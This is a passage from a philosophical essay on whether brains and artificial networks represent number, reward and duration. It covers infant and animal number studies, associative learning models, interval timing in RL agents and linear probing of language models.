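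The researchers gave sequences with different numbers of sounds the same duration, so a newborn couldn't match a longer sequence to a larger array. They also gave the two arrays the same density and item size, so a newborn couldn't match a fast sequence to a crowded array. But newborns might still match fast sounds to wide arrays, because twelve sounds have to come faster than four to fit into the same time, and twelve equally dense objects have to cover more space than four.

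But each newborn heard only one number of sounds, so it had no slower sequence to compare with the fast one. If we want to explain the result without appealing to number, we have to assume that newborns link a particular speed of sounds with a particular width of array, and it's hard to see why they would.

Older children can also compare across the senses. Hilary Barth and others found that preschoolers could say whether there were more dots or more tones about as well as they could compare two sets of dots. After adults stare at many dots for 30 seconds, the next display seems to contain fewer dots than it does. Arrighi, Togoli and Burr (2014), in *A generalized sense of number*, found a similar aftereffect with sequences of events that carried over between hearing and vision in both directions.

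In a commentary published alongside that of de Hevia and colleagues, Frank Durgin draws a different conclusion from such aftereffects. In his experiment, people estimated that a display of 256 dots contained 154 on average, but only 117 after they looked at a dense pattern. Their estimates for 5 dots didn't change. No dots had vanished, so Durgin thinks the pattern altered some continuous quantity, like brightness, that people rely on for large collections. The matching across the senses makes it unlikely that this quantity is always visual, like density. But it could be a general sense of amount that applies to both sounds and dots.

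### Joining the dots

How many things there are depends on what one counts as a thing. In Clarke and Beck's example, a group entering a restaurant is one party, four couples or eight people, but it weighs the same however we count it. They call number a "second-order" property because things have a number only relative to a way of dividing them up. Weight and length don't depend on this, so a general sense of amount might miss it. Sensitivity to how things are divided up would therefore be better evidence that the number sense represents number than sensitivity to order or addition.

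Franconeri, Bemis and Alvarez (*Number estimation relies on a set of segmented objects*, 2009) and Lixia He and colleagues (2009) tested this with thin lines. Both groups showed people displays of small shapes and asked which had more, telling them to ignore the lines. When the lines joined shapes into pairs, people thought there were fewer shapes. A small break in each line greatly reduced the effect. If 24 circles are joined into 12 pairs, cutting a small piece out of every line changes the number of connected objects from 12 to 24 but hardly changes the area, brightness or density of the display.

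Later experiments found the same thing in other displays. People underestimated the number of dots in displays of 16 or 32 when lines connected them, and they even underestimated the number of shapes when an illusion made the shapes appear connected. Chakravarthi (2023) cites several more studies in which connecting lines lowered people's estimates.

Clarke and Beck conclude that the approximate number system is sensitive to an essential property of number, so it meets the weak sensitivity principle. They contrast this case with an experiment in which elephants smelled two covered buckets of sunflower seeds and usually chose the one with more. The choices followed Weber's law, but the elephants may just have preferred the stronger smell. Comparing a few strong-smelling seeds with many faint ones would help show whether the elephants were responding to the number of seeds or the strength of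 the smell.

The dumbbell effect is only partial, however, because people don't see ten joined pairs as ten things. Lauren Aulet and Stella Lourenco object that if people perceived number in a second-order way, they should find it as easy to count the dots as the dumbbells. Clarke and Beck reply, in *Numbers, numerosities, and new directions*, that people don't fully control what their visual system treats as one object. By default it picks out connected things, and trying to ignore the lines only partly overrides this.

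This reply explains why people can't just ignore the lines, but a partial effect still leaves two possibilities. The visual system might treat some pairs as one object and others as two, or the lines might reduce some continuous quantity that isn't a count of anything. Testing stronger connections could help distinguish these. If people are estimating a number of objects, their estimates for joined pairs should fall towards half as the connections become harder to ignore, then level off. There is no obvious reason for a continuous quantity to level off at half.

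### A magnitude of no particular type

Clarke and Beck think that the approximate number system represents ordinary numbers, but imprecisely. Psychologists often say that it represents "numerosity", but Clarke and Beck object that hardly anyone explains what numerosity is. People judge distances imprecisely too, and nobody concludes that they perceive something other than distance. An analog clock and a digital clock both show the time, and Clarke and Beck think that the approximate number system and a schoolchild's idea of "seven" similarly represent the same kind of thing in different ways.

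In *Origins of Objectivity*, Burge suggests that the numerosities the system represents are "pure magnitudes", an idea he takes from the ancient Greek theory of proportion. The theory covers both numbers, which come in whole units, and continuous quantities such as length. A pure magnitude is an amount that isn't specifically either. Suppose a child sees six plums on one plate and three on another. On Burge's view, she could represent the first amount as twice the second, just as she might with the lengths of two sticks, without representing either amount as made up of units.

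Gross, Kowalsky and Burge (2021), in *Representation of pure magnitudes in ANS*, defend pure magnitudes as the simpler explanation. According to Clarke and Beck, they argue that the number sense shows no sign of counting, matching things one to one or adding one to reach the next number. Pure magnitudes have enough structure to explain what it does do, such as comparing amounts, so Gross and colleagues see no reason to attribute more structure to it. They also appeal to Peacocke's view that people perceive lengths without units. They think perception already represents length and weight in terms of pure magnitudes and could measure collections in the same way.

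Clarke and Beck answer that pure magnitudes have too much structure. The Greeks needed them for ratios that no two whole numbers can express, such as the ratio of a square's diagonal to its side, and there is no evidence that the system is sensitive to those ratios. This reply is weak because Clarke and Beck have already argued that a system can represent numbers without being sensitive to everything essential to them, and the same could be true of pure magnitudes. Their objection would therefore count equally against the hypothesis that the system represents numbers.

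Their answer to the point about units is better. On Peacocke's realism, length itself has no units, so someone can perceive it without units and without representing a pure magnitude. And even if people did perceive lengths through pure magnitudes, they might perceive number in some other way. Clarke and Beck cite a study by Darko Odic in which children's precision in judging number developed along a different path from their precision in judging continuous quantities. This suggests that the judgements don't depend on exactly the same processes, though different processes could still produce the same kind of representation.

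The dumbbell studies are the main difficulty for the pure magnitudes view. Gross and colleagues accept that the system is sensitive to what counts as one thing. They say that perception measures different types of magnitude, including the size of an aggregate, which is a collection of things in a particular place. To measure an aggregate, a perceiver has to pick out its members, so joining them would change the result.

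Clarke and Beck respond with a dilemma. If the system represents pure magnitude in general, then what it represents does not distinguish a collection from a length. If it represents the type of magnitude that measures how many members an aggregate has, then it represents natural numbers under another name.

The second half of the dilemma needs more argument, because a system can represent an amount without representing it *as* an amount of its own type. Ball, in *Sizes, Ratios, Approximations*, suggests that the system might represent the size of a collection, which is in fact a number, without representing it as something that comes in whole steps. When Clarke and Beck say that the system represents numbers, they mean that it refers to them, and they allow that it presents them very differently from the way a mathematician does. On that reading, Clarke and Beck could largely agree with Gross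 and colleagues about which property of the plums the child perceives, and disagree about how she perceives it.

Checking accuracy wouldn't easily settle this disagreement. If a child's state presents a plate as holding roughly so many plums, both sides can call it accurate when the plate holds about that many. They have to look at what the child's mind does with the state. Comparing and adding work equally well for numbers and lengths, so Ball thinks a system limited to such operations arguably wouldn't represent its magnitudes as varying in whole steps. Sensitivity to one-to-one matching would be evidence that it represented them as cardinal numbers, the numbers we use to say how many things there are.

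### Marshall's multitudes and Buijsman's four circles

Marshall (2021), in *The number sense represents multitudes and magnitudes*, doubts that anyone perceives numbers. He argues that if number is second-order, the senses can't perceive it. He thinks we can explain just as much by saying that people perceive multitudes, the many objects themselves. He also objects that Clarke and Beck rely too much on the dumbbell studies.

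Clarke and Beck reply that it is an objective fact that there are five apples on a counter, and that perception often goes beyond what the sensors register directly. This shows that people could perceive number, but Marshall's other point needs a separate answer, because someone might see a multitude without representing how many things are in it.

The best answer comes from experiments on memory. In one of Barth's experiments, children saw a set of dots, watched something cover it, and then compared it with a new set. The displays contained up to 58 dots, but people can hold only about three or four separate objects in visual memory. The children must therefore have kept some summary of how many dots there were, or at least of how much there was, rather than the multitude itself.

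Clarke and Beck use this experiment against Bermúdez (2021), who proposes in *The number sense does not represent numbers, but cardinality comparisons* that the system represents one collection as larger than another without representing how many things either contains. It could do this by pairing off their members and detecting which collection has some left over. The children couldn't have paired off the dots, because they no longer saw them or remembered them separately.

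Buijsman (2021), in *Second-order characteristics don't favor a number-representing ANS*, thinks the approximate number system may combine information from different senses into a pure magnitude. This would explain why the elephant experiment is unconvincing, since an elephant can solve the task by smell alone and has nothing to combine. He also argues that magnitudes meet the weak sensitivity principle just as well as numbers do, because the system is sensitive to order and addition, which are essential to magnitudes.

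Buijsman tries to explain the remaining case, the dumbbells, by a separate system that tracks up to about four objects precisely. Buijsman says that one of Franconeri and colleagues' experiments used only four circles, and that He and colleagues never connected more than two pairs. If so, the system might have tracked the few connected objects and interfered with people's estimates. Clarke and Beck reply that Buijsman was misled by a figure in the original paper. The experiment used 12, 24 or 48 circles, with anything from none to all of them connected. Another study used ten connected pairs. The tracking system couldn't follow that many objects, so this part of Buijsman's explanation fails.

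### Which findings would favour each view

To show that the system represents only a proxy, a sceptic would need a rule for combining area, density and similar features that predicted people's answers in many different displays. The rule would also have to predict the effect of a small break in a line and explain what newborns match when they match sounds to objects. If the only rule that worked always gave the number, that would support the view that the system works out number indirectly.

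The system might not represent number specifically if it confused number with other quantities. Clarke and Beck mention that young children confuse heat with temperature, so neither is the right description of what they represent. Suppose an animal learns to choose the larger of two groups of berries and then, without further training, chooses the larger of two puddles of juice. It might represent number and volume separately, or use one representation of amount for both. The second explanation would gain support if fatigue or practice with puddles also changed how many berries the animal seemed to see.

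Buijsman suggests checking whether the system's representations are specific to one sense or shared across senses and with written numerals. Representations shared across the senses could be of either numbers or pure magnitudes, though, because both are general enough to apply to sounds and shapes. Sensitivity to one-to-one matching in large collections would be better evidence that the system represents number.

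Single neurons could provide another test. Clarke and Beck report that some neurons in the intraparietal sulcus of monkeys fire most for a particular number of items, such as seven, and less for six or eight. Researchers have found units with similar preferences in artificial networks. An experimenter could record the same neurons while a monkey compared lengths and while it looked at dots joined into dumbbells. If the neurons that the monkey relied on to judge number also tracked the ratios between lengths, that would favour the view that the number sense represents pure magnitudes. If they did not track length, but responded to seven dumbbells much as they did to seven separate dots, that would favour the view that it represents number.

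## Can a learning system be shaped by a quantity without storing it?

A learning system can change because of a quantity without keeping any record of it. Suppose a savings account holds £100. The owner may have paid in £100 once or £50 twice, and the balance alone doesn't show which. In *Learning and Memory*, the psychologist Gallistel (2008) argues that the most popular theory of learning treats an animal's memory like this balance, as something that many quantities change but from which none can be recovered.

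### One number, many histories

In Ivan Pavlov's experiments, dogs that often heard a sound before getting food began to salivate at the sound. On the associative theory, each pairing strengthens a connection between the sound and the food. Most neuroscientists think the connection consists of synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, which pass signals on more strongly as the dog learns. Gallistel points out that the strength of an association seems to depend on the delay before the food, how tasty the food is, and the number and spacing of the pairings. He developed the argument with Adam King in *Memory and the Computational Brain* (2009), and *The Demise of the Synapse As the Locus of Memory* uses it to argue that memory can't lie only in the synapses.

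The best-known formula for learning of this kind comes from Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner, who published it in 1972. For a single signal, it says:

change in strength = learning rate × (reward − current strength)

With a learning rate of 0.5 and a strength that starts at zero, a reward of 1 raises an animal's strength by 0.5 × (1 − 0), to 0.5. A second reward of 1 raises it by 0.5 × (1 − 0.5), to 0.75. Another animal has only one trial, with a reward of 1.5. Its strength rises by 0.5 × (1.5 − 0), which is also 0.75. From then on, the formula gives both animals the same strength if they get the same rewards. For example, another reward of 1 would raise both to 0.875.

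A function is invertible if one can work out its inputs from its result. This function isn't, because 0.75 could have come from two small rewards or a single large one. The formula leaves out delay, but including it would make the inputs even harder to recover. If a long delay halved the learning rate, a reward of 2 after a long delay would have the same effect as a reward of 1 after a short one.

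Gallistel also argues that the brain couldn't read a synapse's strength even if the function were invertible. The receiving cell gets the strength of the synapse multiplied by the strength of the incoming signal. A synapse of strength 0.75 with a signal of 4 produces 3, and so does a synapse of strength 0.5 with a signal of 6. This objection is weaker because it applies only if the signal's strength isn't available to the receiving cell. In the Rescorla-Wagner formula, a signal counts as 1 when present and 0 when absent, so when only one signal is present, the product equals the synapse's strength.

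### What the number might stand for instead

The strength in the formula doesn't record the size of any particular reward, but it could still be an estimate of how much reward to expect. After many trials with a reward of 1, it gets very close to 1, and if the reward varies, it stays near the recent average reward. If it is an estimate, 0.75 is too low for the animal that always gets 1, and much too low for the one that gets 1.5.

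Gershman (2025), in *Bridging Computation and Representation in Associative Learning*, works out the value the formula settles on when the signal lasts for some time. If a ten-second tone always ends with a food pellet, the predicted reward settles at a tenth of a pellet per second. Two pellets during a twenty-second tone would give the same value. The prediction therefore matches the rate of reward during the tone, but not the tone's duration or the number of pellets.

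This brings the associative theory closer to its rival. In 2000, Gallistel and John Gibbon proposed that animals estimate rates of reward, and respond to a signal when the rate during the signal is far enough above the background rate. Gershman shows that a learning rule much like Rescorla and Wagner's can estimate these rates. He thinks the important difference between the theories is how the animal turns its estimates into a response. When a tone signals food and experimenters also give animals free food between tones, the animals respond less to the tone, although the rate of reward during it hasn't changed. We would expect this if the animals compared the tone with the background, but not if they followed only the total reward predicted during the tone.

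Even so, a value can settle at the right level without being an estimate. Suppose a cup of tea at 80 degrees is in a room at 20, and the difference halves every ten minutes. The tea cools to 50 degrees and then to 35, so its temperature follows the Rescorla-Wagner formula with a learning rate of 0.5. Nobody would say that the tea, at 35 degrees, has overestimated the room's temperature by 15 degrees. On Burge's view, we would need a further reason to think that accuracy belongs in the explanation of the animal's state. The free-food experiments help somewhat, because they show what the animal does with the value. But a pair of scales also responds to the difference between two quantities, so comparison alone isn't enough.

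### Several numbers together

The other reply to Gallistel is that several strengths can preserve what one loses. Suppose an animal has two connections that learn from the same rewards, one with a learning rate of 0.5 and the other with a rate of 0.1:

| History | Strength at rate 0.5 | Strength at rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two trials with reward 1 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| One trial with reward 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
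| Twenty trials with reward 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.66 |

If the reward was the same on every trial, the two strengths together determine both its size and the number of trials. Whatever the reward's size, the faster connection is five times as strong as the slower one after one trial and about 3.9 times as strong after two. If the rewards varied, many histories would again produce the same two strengths, and telling them apart would take more connections.

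Ostojic and Fusi (2013), in *Synaptic encoding of temporal contiguity*, prove something similar for a large class of models of how synapses change. In these models, average synaptic strength rises with the probability that one event follows another, so it is higher if food follows a tone three times in four than if food follows it once in four. The result concerns probabilities, not delays or the size of rewards, but it counts against Gallistel's claim that changes in synapses "cannot encode anything".

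Gallistel could answer that a mathematician can work out the probability from the synapses but the animal's brain may have no way to do so. In *Learning and Representation* (2017), he requires a memory to carry information forward in a form that later computations can use. His model case is the running total that guides an ant home. This total must not decay, because if it shrank while the ant sat still, the brain would represent the ant as getting closer to home. In *The Coding Question* (2017), he suggests that the brain stores at least some quantities in molecules inside its cells, not in synapses.

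Burge would count much less of this as representation, since he denies that the ant's total must represent distance. Gallistel also counts as representation the bits a computer stores while it controls the temperature of a chemical bath. Gallistel's argument is therefore better for showing that a system lacks a representation than for showing that it has one. If a system has kept nothing from which it could recover a quantity, it has no memory of that quantity. But a system that has kept the quantity in a usable form may still not represent it by Burge's standard.

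### Clocks and ripples

Animals do retain something about the length of intervals. McMillan, Spetch and colleagues describe a standard experiment in *It's All a Matter of Time*, in which an animal gets food for its first response after, for example, 30 seconds. After the animal learns this, the experimenters add some much longer trials without food. On these trials, the animal's average response rate peaks at around 30 seconds and then falls. A single strength of association between a signal and food can't explain the peak, because it carries no information about when the food is due.

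One explanation is that the brain has a dedicated clock. In the most cited theory, a pacemaker sends out pulses and a counter adds them up. At ten pulses a second, the counter reaches 300 when the food arrives, and the animal stores this number. On later trials, the animal starts responding when the count nears 300 and stops when it is well past 300. As long as the pacemaker is steady, one can calculate the interval from the stored number, which is what Gallistel wants from a memory.

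In *Dedicated and intrinsic models of time perception*, Ivry and Schlerf (2008) contrast clocks like this with intrinsic timing, in which no part of the brain specialises in time. When a stone falls into a pond, the ripples keep spreading, so a photograph of them shows roughly how long ago it fell. Similarly, a sound sets off activity that keeps changing as it moves through a network of neurons. The network is therefore in a different state at the end of a short sound than at the end of a long one, and the brain can learn to recognise these states without counting anything.

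Ripples are a flawed way to measure time because they depend on what was already happening in the pond, so the photograph will look different if another stone fell just before. Similarly, people judge intervals of about a tenth of a second much less well when the sounds around them vary. Varying the sounds doesn't have this effect on intervals of a second, so ripples in the brain may fade too soon to time intervals much longer than a tenth of a second.

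Ivry and Schlerf also think intrinsic timing has trouble explaining how people compare durations across the senses, such as a tone with a flash. In one of the studies they describe, people practised judging half-second displays on the left side of their vision. They improved by about 60 percent, and did just as well when the displays moved to the right. That would be odd if the neurons that process the left side were doing the timing. On the other hand, magnetic stimulation over a brain area that handles visual motion made people worse at judging how long a display lasted, but not a tone.

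Paton and Buonomano (2018), in *The Neural Basis of Timing*, argue firmly for intrinsic timing. They compare time with space, for which the brain has many maps instead of one. They also describe people who spent ten days practising judging intervals of 100 milliseconds. The smallest difference these people could detect fell from 24 percent to 12 percent, but they got no better at 50, 200 or 500 milliseconds. This is hard to explain if practice makes a single clock more precise, although people might instead have learned which of the brain's timing signals to rely on.

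Neither kind of timing settles whether an animal represents time. A kitchen timer is a dedicated clock and represents nothing, while an animal without one might represent durations very well. But the mechanism does affect what else the animal can easily do. A count of 300 is twice a count of 150, so a brain that stores counts already has what it needs to compare two durations. Two patterns of ripples don't by themselves show that one duration was twice the other, and an animal could recognise both patterns without treating them as amounts of the same type.

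### Timing with a moving gaze

Both ways of keeping time have appeared in artificial agents. In *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019) trained neural networks to reproduce intervals. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions and training adjusts its weights so that it gets more reward. The agent could move its gaze around a simulated screen. A red flash began an interval and a yellow flash ended it. The agent then had to wait for the same length of time before looking at a target. The ten intervals ranged from 10 to 100 frames, or about 0.17 to 1.67 seconds. The researchers rewarded the agent if its wait was close enough to the interval, and reduced the permitted error as it succeeded.

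One type of agent had a recurrent network with 128 units, which carries some activity from one frame to the next. It learned to reproduce the intervals almost perfectly, including intervals it hadn't met in training, some outside the training range. Deverett and colleagues summarised the activity of its memory units as a single number. The number rose steadily after the red flash, began to fall at the yellow flash, and returned to its starting level once the same amount of time had passed.

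An hourglass can also reproduce an interval. If someone starts it at the red flash and turns it over at the yellow one, the sand runs out after an equal time. This works for any interval up to the hourglass's full running time, including ones nobody has tried before. So the agent's success with new intervals shows that it hadn't just memorised ten durations, but it doesn't show that the agent represents duration.

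The agent learned the task just as well when the researchers gave its recurrent network random weights and never adjusted them, so its clock didn't have to come from training that network. Presumably the random network's activity kept changing after each flash, and the rest of the agent learned to use those changes, much as in intrinsic timing.

Another type of agent had a feedforward network, which keeps no activity from one frame to the next. It still learned the task, though more slowly and less accurately, and it did worse on new intervals. After the red flash, its gaze moved along much the same path on every trial. At the yellow flash, it turned onto another path, which led to the target. A person could similarly reproduce an interval without a watch by walking away from her house along one side of the street until a bell rings, then crossing over and walking back at the same pace. The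 walk home would take as long as the walk out. She wouldn't have to remember that the bell had rung, because she could tell from which side of the street she was on.

Deverett and colleagues compare this with rats that learned to time an interval by going through a fixed routine of movements. Like people, the feedforward agent tended to make the shortest intervals too long and the longest too short. Its answers also varied more for longer intervals, as people's do, though the increase was not quite proportional to the interval, as it would be under Weber's law. The agent with an internal counter resembled people less. So a human-like pattern of errors is poor evidence that an agent keeps time internally.

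### Waiting for the soup

Later studies have tried to make it harder for agents to succeed without timing. In *Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent* (2025), agents watched a video and had to mark a fixed interval, for example by choosing a certain action on every fourth frame. Some of them trained on a blank video, which contains nothing that changes with time. *Deep reinforcement learning with time-scale invariant memory* (2024) describes agents with a memory designed to work over short and long periods. These agents waited in a maze for one of six durations, then went one way after the three shorter durations and the other way after the three longer ones.

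*Chronocooked* (Pednekar, Garrido-Pérez and colleagues, 2026) presents a series of timing tasks in a simple cooking game. The agent puts an onion in an oven, waits for soup and delivers it to a counter. In the basic task, the soup is ready after a fixed time, between 4 and 24 steps, but nothing on the screen shows when. The agent gets a reward of 1 for delivering the soup and loses nothing by trying the oven too early, so it can succeed by trying the oven at every step until the soup comes out, without any estimate of the cooking time.

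The researchers recorded when each agent began its final run of attempts to open the oven. The agent without recurrence began almost at once, whatever the cooking time. Recurrent agents with 125 or 256 memory units waited, and waited longer when the soup took longer to cook, although they got the same reward for delivering it as the agent that never waited. The usual training method discounts later rewards, so the agents had a reason not to start trying the oven too late, but no reason to avoid trying it early.

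Pednekar and colleagues also asked whether these agents were timing the soup with their movements, as someone might by tapping a finger. They counted how many different sequences of actions an agent used while it waited. An agent that always steps up and down four times may be using the steps as a clock, while one whose movements vary is more likely to be keeping time internally. The recurrent agents with more memory used many different sequences. This is reasonable evidence of internal timing, but an agent's movements could also vary because it has a separate routine for each starting position. To check, an experimenter could move the agent to another square while it waits and see whether it still goes to the oven on time.

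In a harder version, the agent gets less reward if it takes the soup out too early or too late. The agent without recurrence could now time this correctly when given some leeway, and one of its training runs succeeded even without leeway. Since it had no memory, it must have relied on something it could see to time the soup, probably its own position in the kitchen. Its constant attempts to open the oven in the basic task therefore showed only that it didn't need to time anything there, not that it was unable to.

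The harder version also has up to five cooking times, each with its own signal on the oven. With some leeway allowed, a type of recurrent network modelled on biological neurons mastered all five in 83 percent of training runs, while the type that Deverett and colleagues used did so in only 42 percent. With no leeway, the first type failed even with one cooking time, but the second could manage at least one. An agent's success at timing can therefore depend heavily on how much precision the task requires.

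### Which of these agents represents a duration?

Burge would first ask whether the agents perceive anything. If they do, the recurrent agent in the experiment with flashes is a good candidate for representing time by his standard, because it uses its sensitivity to time to connect one thing it sees with another. The feedforward agent is a much weaker candidate. It responds at each moment to what is on the screen, and the position of its gaze explains what it does next. If its states represent anything, they are more likely to represent position than duration. If an experimenter moved its gaze forward along the path without letting any time pass, the agent should wait too long after the yellow flash, as if the interval had been longer.

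Peacocke requires a system to keep representations of past events and adjust them as time passes. The recurrent agent's counter seems to do this at first, since it goes up with the time since the red flash. But after the yellow flash it counts down, and the length of the interval can no longer be worked out from the count alone. A count of 30 could mean that the interval lasted 50 frames and ended 20 frames ago, or that it lasted 40 frames and ended 10 frames ago. The agent can use the count to time its look at the target, but the count, like the strength of 0.75, doesn't determine which past events produced it. Other units in the network might still preserve the length of the interval. Researchers could test whether the agent can use that information by having it indicate afterwards which of two intervals was longer.

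The cooking agents could meet their deadlines with something like the timer Peacocke suggests for the amakihi. An agent that has learned five cooking times may just have five fixed delays, each triggered by a different signal. As with the bird, a new use of the same interval would be harder to explain this way. For instance, without further training, the agent might fetch a second onion while a slow soup cooked but stay by the oven for a quick one.

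## If a quantity can be read out of a network, does the network represent it?

A researcher can work out a quantity from a network's activations even if the activations don't represent it, just as the surveyor can work out a pole's height from its shadow even if the shadow represents nothing. Researchers have developed several tests that go further than reading out a quantity, and each comes close to something that Burge or Peacocke requires.

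### Fitting a probe

The simplest probe is a linear one, which predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of activations. If an input gives a network's units the activations a₁, a₂ and so on up to aₙ, the prediction is:

w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

The researcher runs the network on many inputs for which she already knows the quantity. She then chooses the weights w and the constant b that minimize the squared errors, usually with a penalty for large weights. The network itself doesn't change. Finally, she tests the probe on inputs she held back, because a probe with 8,000 weights can usually fit 5,000 examples perfectly even if the activations are random.

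Researchers often score a probe on the held-back inputs with R², which compares the probe's squared errors with those from always guessing the average. Suppose the true values are 10, 20 and 30, and the probe predicts 12, 20 and 28. Its squared errors add up to 8. Guessing 20 every time gives a total of 200, so R² is 1 − 8/200, or 0.96. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0.

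### A map inside a language model

*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023), a well-known early study, used linear probes on Llama-2, a family of language models with 7 to 70 billion weights. These models learn to predict the next token of a text, which is a word or part of a word. Gurnee and Tegmark gave them newspaper headlines and the names of nearly 40,000 places around the world, places in the United States and New York City, historical figures, and works of art and entertainment. They recorded the activations at the last token of each name or headline and trained the probes to predict the latitude and longitude of the places and the dates associated with the other items.

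For places around the world, the probe on the largest model had an R² of 0.911. A nonlinear probe did only slightly better, at 0.926, so a weighted sum can extract nearly all the information that it found. The scores rose through the first half of the network's layers and then levelled off. Asking the model for a place's location made little difference to the scores, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered them.

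Some sensitivity to location is unsurprising in a model trained on text, because texts mention nearby places together. Earlier researchers had recovered a rough map of a few hundred cities from word statistics alone. But Gurnee and Tegmark noticed that a probe could predict latitude quite well even if the model had only one feature for each country, which is on when a place is in that country and off otherwise. The probe could give the Kenya feature a weight of 0, the Egypt feature 27 and the Norway feature 64, which are roughly those countries' latitudes. Nothing in the model would place Norway north of Egypt. The latitudes would be in the probe's weights, which the researchers fitted using a real map.

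To test this, they left a whole country out of the probe's training and then had it locate places there. They measured error by the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to the right spot than the prediction for the place in question. Random guessing gives 0.5. They did the same with American states, New York's boroughs, and centuries, decades or years. The largest model's results were:

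| What the probe predicted | R² | Error, group included in training | Error, group left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.911 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| Places in the United States | 0.864 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| Places in New York City | 0.359 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures' year of death | 0.835 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Release dates of songs, films and books | 0.885 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Dates of headlines | 0.746 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

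The error for places in the world more than doubled when their country was missing from the probe's training data, but stayed well below 0.5. The probe tended to put a missing country in the right direction from the others but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has learned spatial features and that the probe memorises how to turn the model's coordinates into degrees. They accept that the model might instead have features for groups that cross borders. For example, if the model had a feature for Scandinavia, a probe trained without any Norwegian towns could still put one in the north, because it would have learned from Swedish towns what weight to give that feature.

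The results for dates are stronger, since leaving out a century hardly mattered. But the same explanation is still possible, because a feature for the Renaissance would apply to people from more than one century.

### Measuring the poles in bits

Country features pose a problem because a probe's score depends on more than one thing. In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) separate four kinds of evidence that neuroscientists use when they claim that brain activity represents something. They think the same scheme would suit artificial networks.

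Three of their measures use entropy, the amount of uncertainty about something. Uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities is one bit. The information that a state carries about a feature is the amount by which knowing the state reduces the uncertainty about the feature. The four dimensions are:

- **Sensitivity** is the information the state carries about the feature, divided by the feature's entropy. It is 1 if one can always work out the feature from the state.
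- **Specificity** is the same information divided by the state's entropy. It is 1 if the feature accounts for all the variation in the state.
- **Invariance** is 1 if, once the feature is fixed, other things make no difference to the state. It is 0 if they account for all the remaining variation.
- **Functionality** is the use of the state in later processing. It is a matter of cause and effect, so measuring information can't establish it.

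We can calculate the first three for poles that are 1 or 2 metres tall and stand 10 or 20 metres away, with all four cases equally likely. Suppose a state follows only the ratio of a pole's size to its distance, much as the image on the retina does:

| Pole | Ratio of size to distance |
|---|---|
| 1 m at 10 m | 0.1 |
| 1 m at 20 m | 0.05 |
| 2 m at 10 m | 0.2 |
| 2 m at 20 m | 0.1 |

Before we know the state, we have 1 bit of uncertainty about size. If the ratio is 0.05, the pole is 1 metre tall, and if it is 0.2, the pole is 2 metres tall. If it is 0.1, which happens half the time, both sizes are equally likely and the full bit of uncertainty remains. The average remaining uncertainty is therefore 0.5 bits, so the state carries 0.5 bits about size and its sensitivity to size is 0.5.

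The ratio is 0.1 half the time and takes each of the other values a quarter of the time, which gives it an entropy of 1.5 bits. Its specificity to size is 0.5 / 1.5, or one third. Its invariance to distance is 0, because for a given size, the distance determines the ratio.

So the state has no size constancy, but someone who used it to guess the size would be right three times out of four, compared with half the time by chance. If the experimenter puts every pole 10 metres away, the ratio determines the size exactly, and sensitivity rises to 1. A probe could score perfectly in such an experiment by using a state that halves whenever a pole's distance doubles.

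A probe can also miss information. Pohl and colleagues note that a probe's performance gives only a lower bound on sensitivity, because a more flexible probe or more data might do better. Some states carry no information about a feature on their own but a lot in combination with something else. Suppose a unit is on when the ratio is 0.1 and off otherwise. It is on for one 1-metre pole and one 2-metre pole, so by itself it carries no information about size, but anyone who also knows the distance can work out the size from it.

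We also shouldn't expect sensitivity to rise as a network processes an image, because information about the original feature can't increase along a chain of causes. If the image contains enough cues to determine a pole's size, the information is already there before the network processes it. A visual system that achieves size constancy puts that information into a state that no longer varies with distance. This is why invariance is closer than sensitivity to what interests Burge. Pohl and colleagues cite him when they describe invariance as the possible result of an inference about the world.

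### When the probe does the sum

A probe can even recover size perfectly from a network that never works it out. Suppose one unit holds the logarithm of the ratio of size to distance, and another holds the logarithm of distance. A logarithm to base 2 is the power to which one must raise 2 to get a number, so the logarithm of 8 is 3. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the numbers, and the ratio multiplied by the distance is the size. A linear probe that gives both units a weight of 1 therefore gets the logarithm of the size:

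| Pole | Log of ratio | Log of distance | Sum | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m at 10 m | −3.32 | 3.32 | 0 | 1 m |
| 1 m at 20 m | −4.32 | 4.32 | 0 | 1 m |
| 2 m at 10 m | −2.32 | 3.32 | 1 | 2 m |
| 2 m at 20 m | −3.32 | 4.32 | 1 | 2 m |

The probe's prediction is right for every pole and doesn't change with distance, but the probe may be the only thing that adds the two numbers. The network might use them separately, the ratio to determine whether a pole fits in the picture and the distance to determine when to brake.

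Testing on new poles doesn't reveal this. A 4-metre pole at 40 metres has a ratio of 0.1, so the units hold −3.32 and 5.32. Their sum is 2, which correctly gives a size of 4 metres. The probe generalises because the relation between size, ratio and distance holds for all poles, whether the network or the probe does the adding.

Measuring invariance helps only if the researcher measures it in the network itself rather than in the probe's output. The probe's output is invariant to distance, but the pair of units isn't, because one of them changes whenever the distance does. The pair's sensitivity to size is 1, and its invariance to distance is 0.

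A defender of probes could reply that the network has the size available even if it hasn't calculated it yet, because a single unit in the next layer could add the two activations with the same weights as the probe. This is a good reason to prefer linear probes to flexible ones, which might do calculations that the network would need many layers for. But it shows only that the network *could* get the size in one step. Whether it does depends on the network's own weights, not the probe's.

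### Labels that mean nothing

Researchers have long worried that probes do too much of the work, but the usual check is for memorising rather than adding. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on ELMo, a language model, to predict the part of speech of each word in a sentence, using 45 categories. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random category, so that "dog" might always be a number 17, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these. Nothing about grammar helps with this control task. The probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores the probe's selectivity:

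| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

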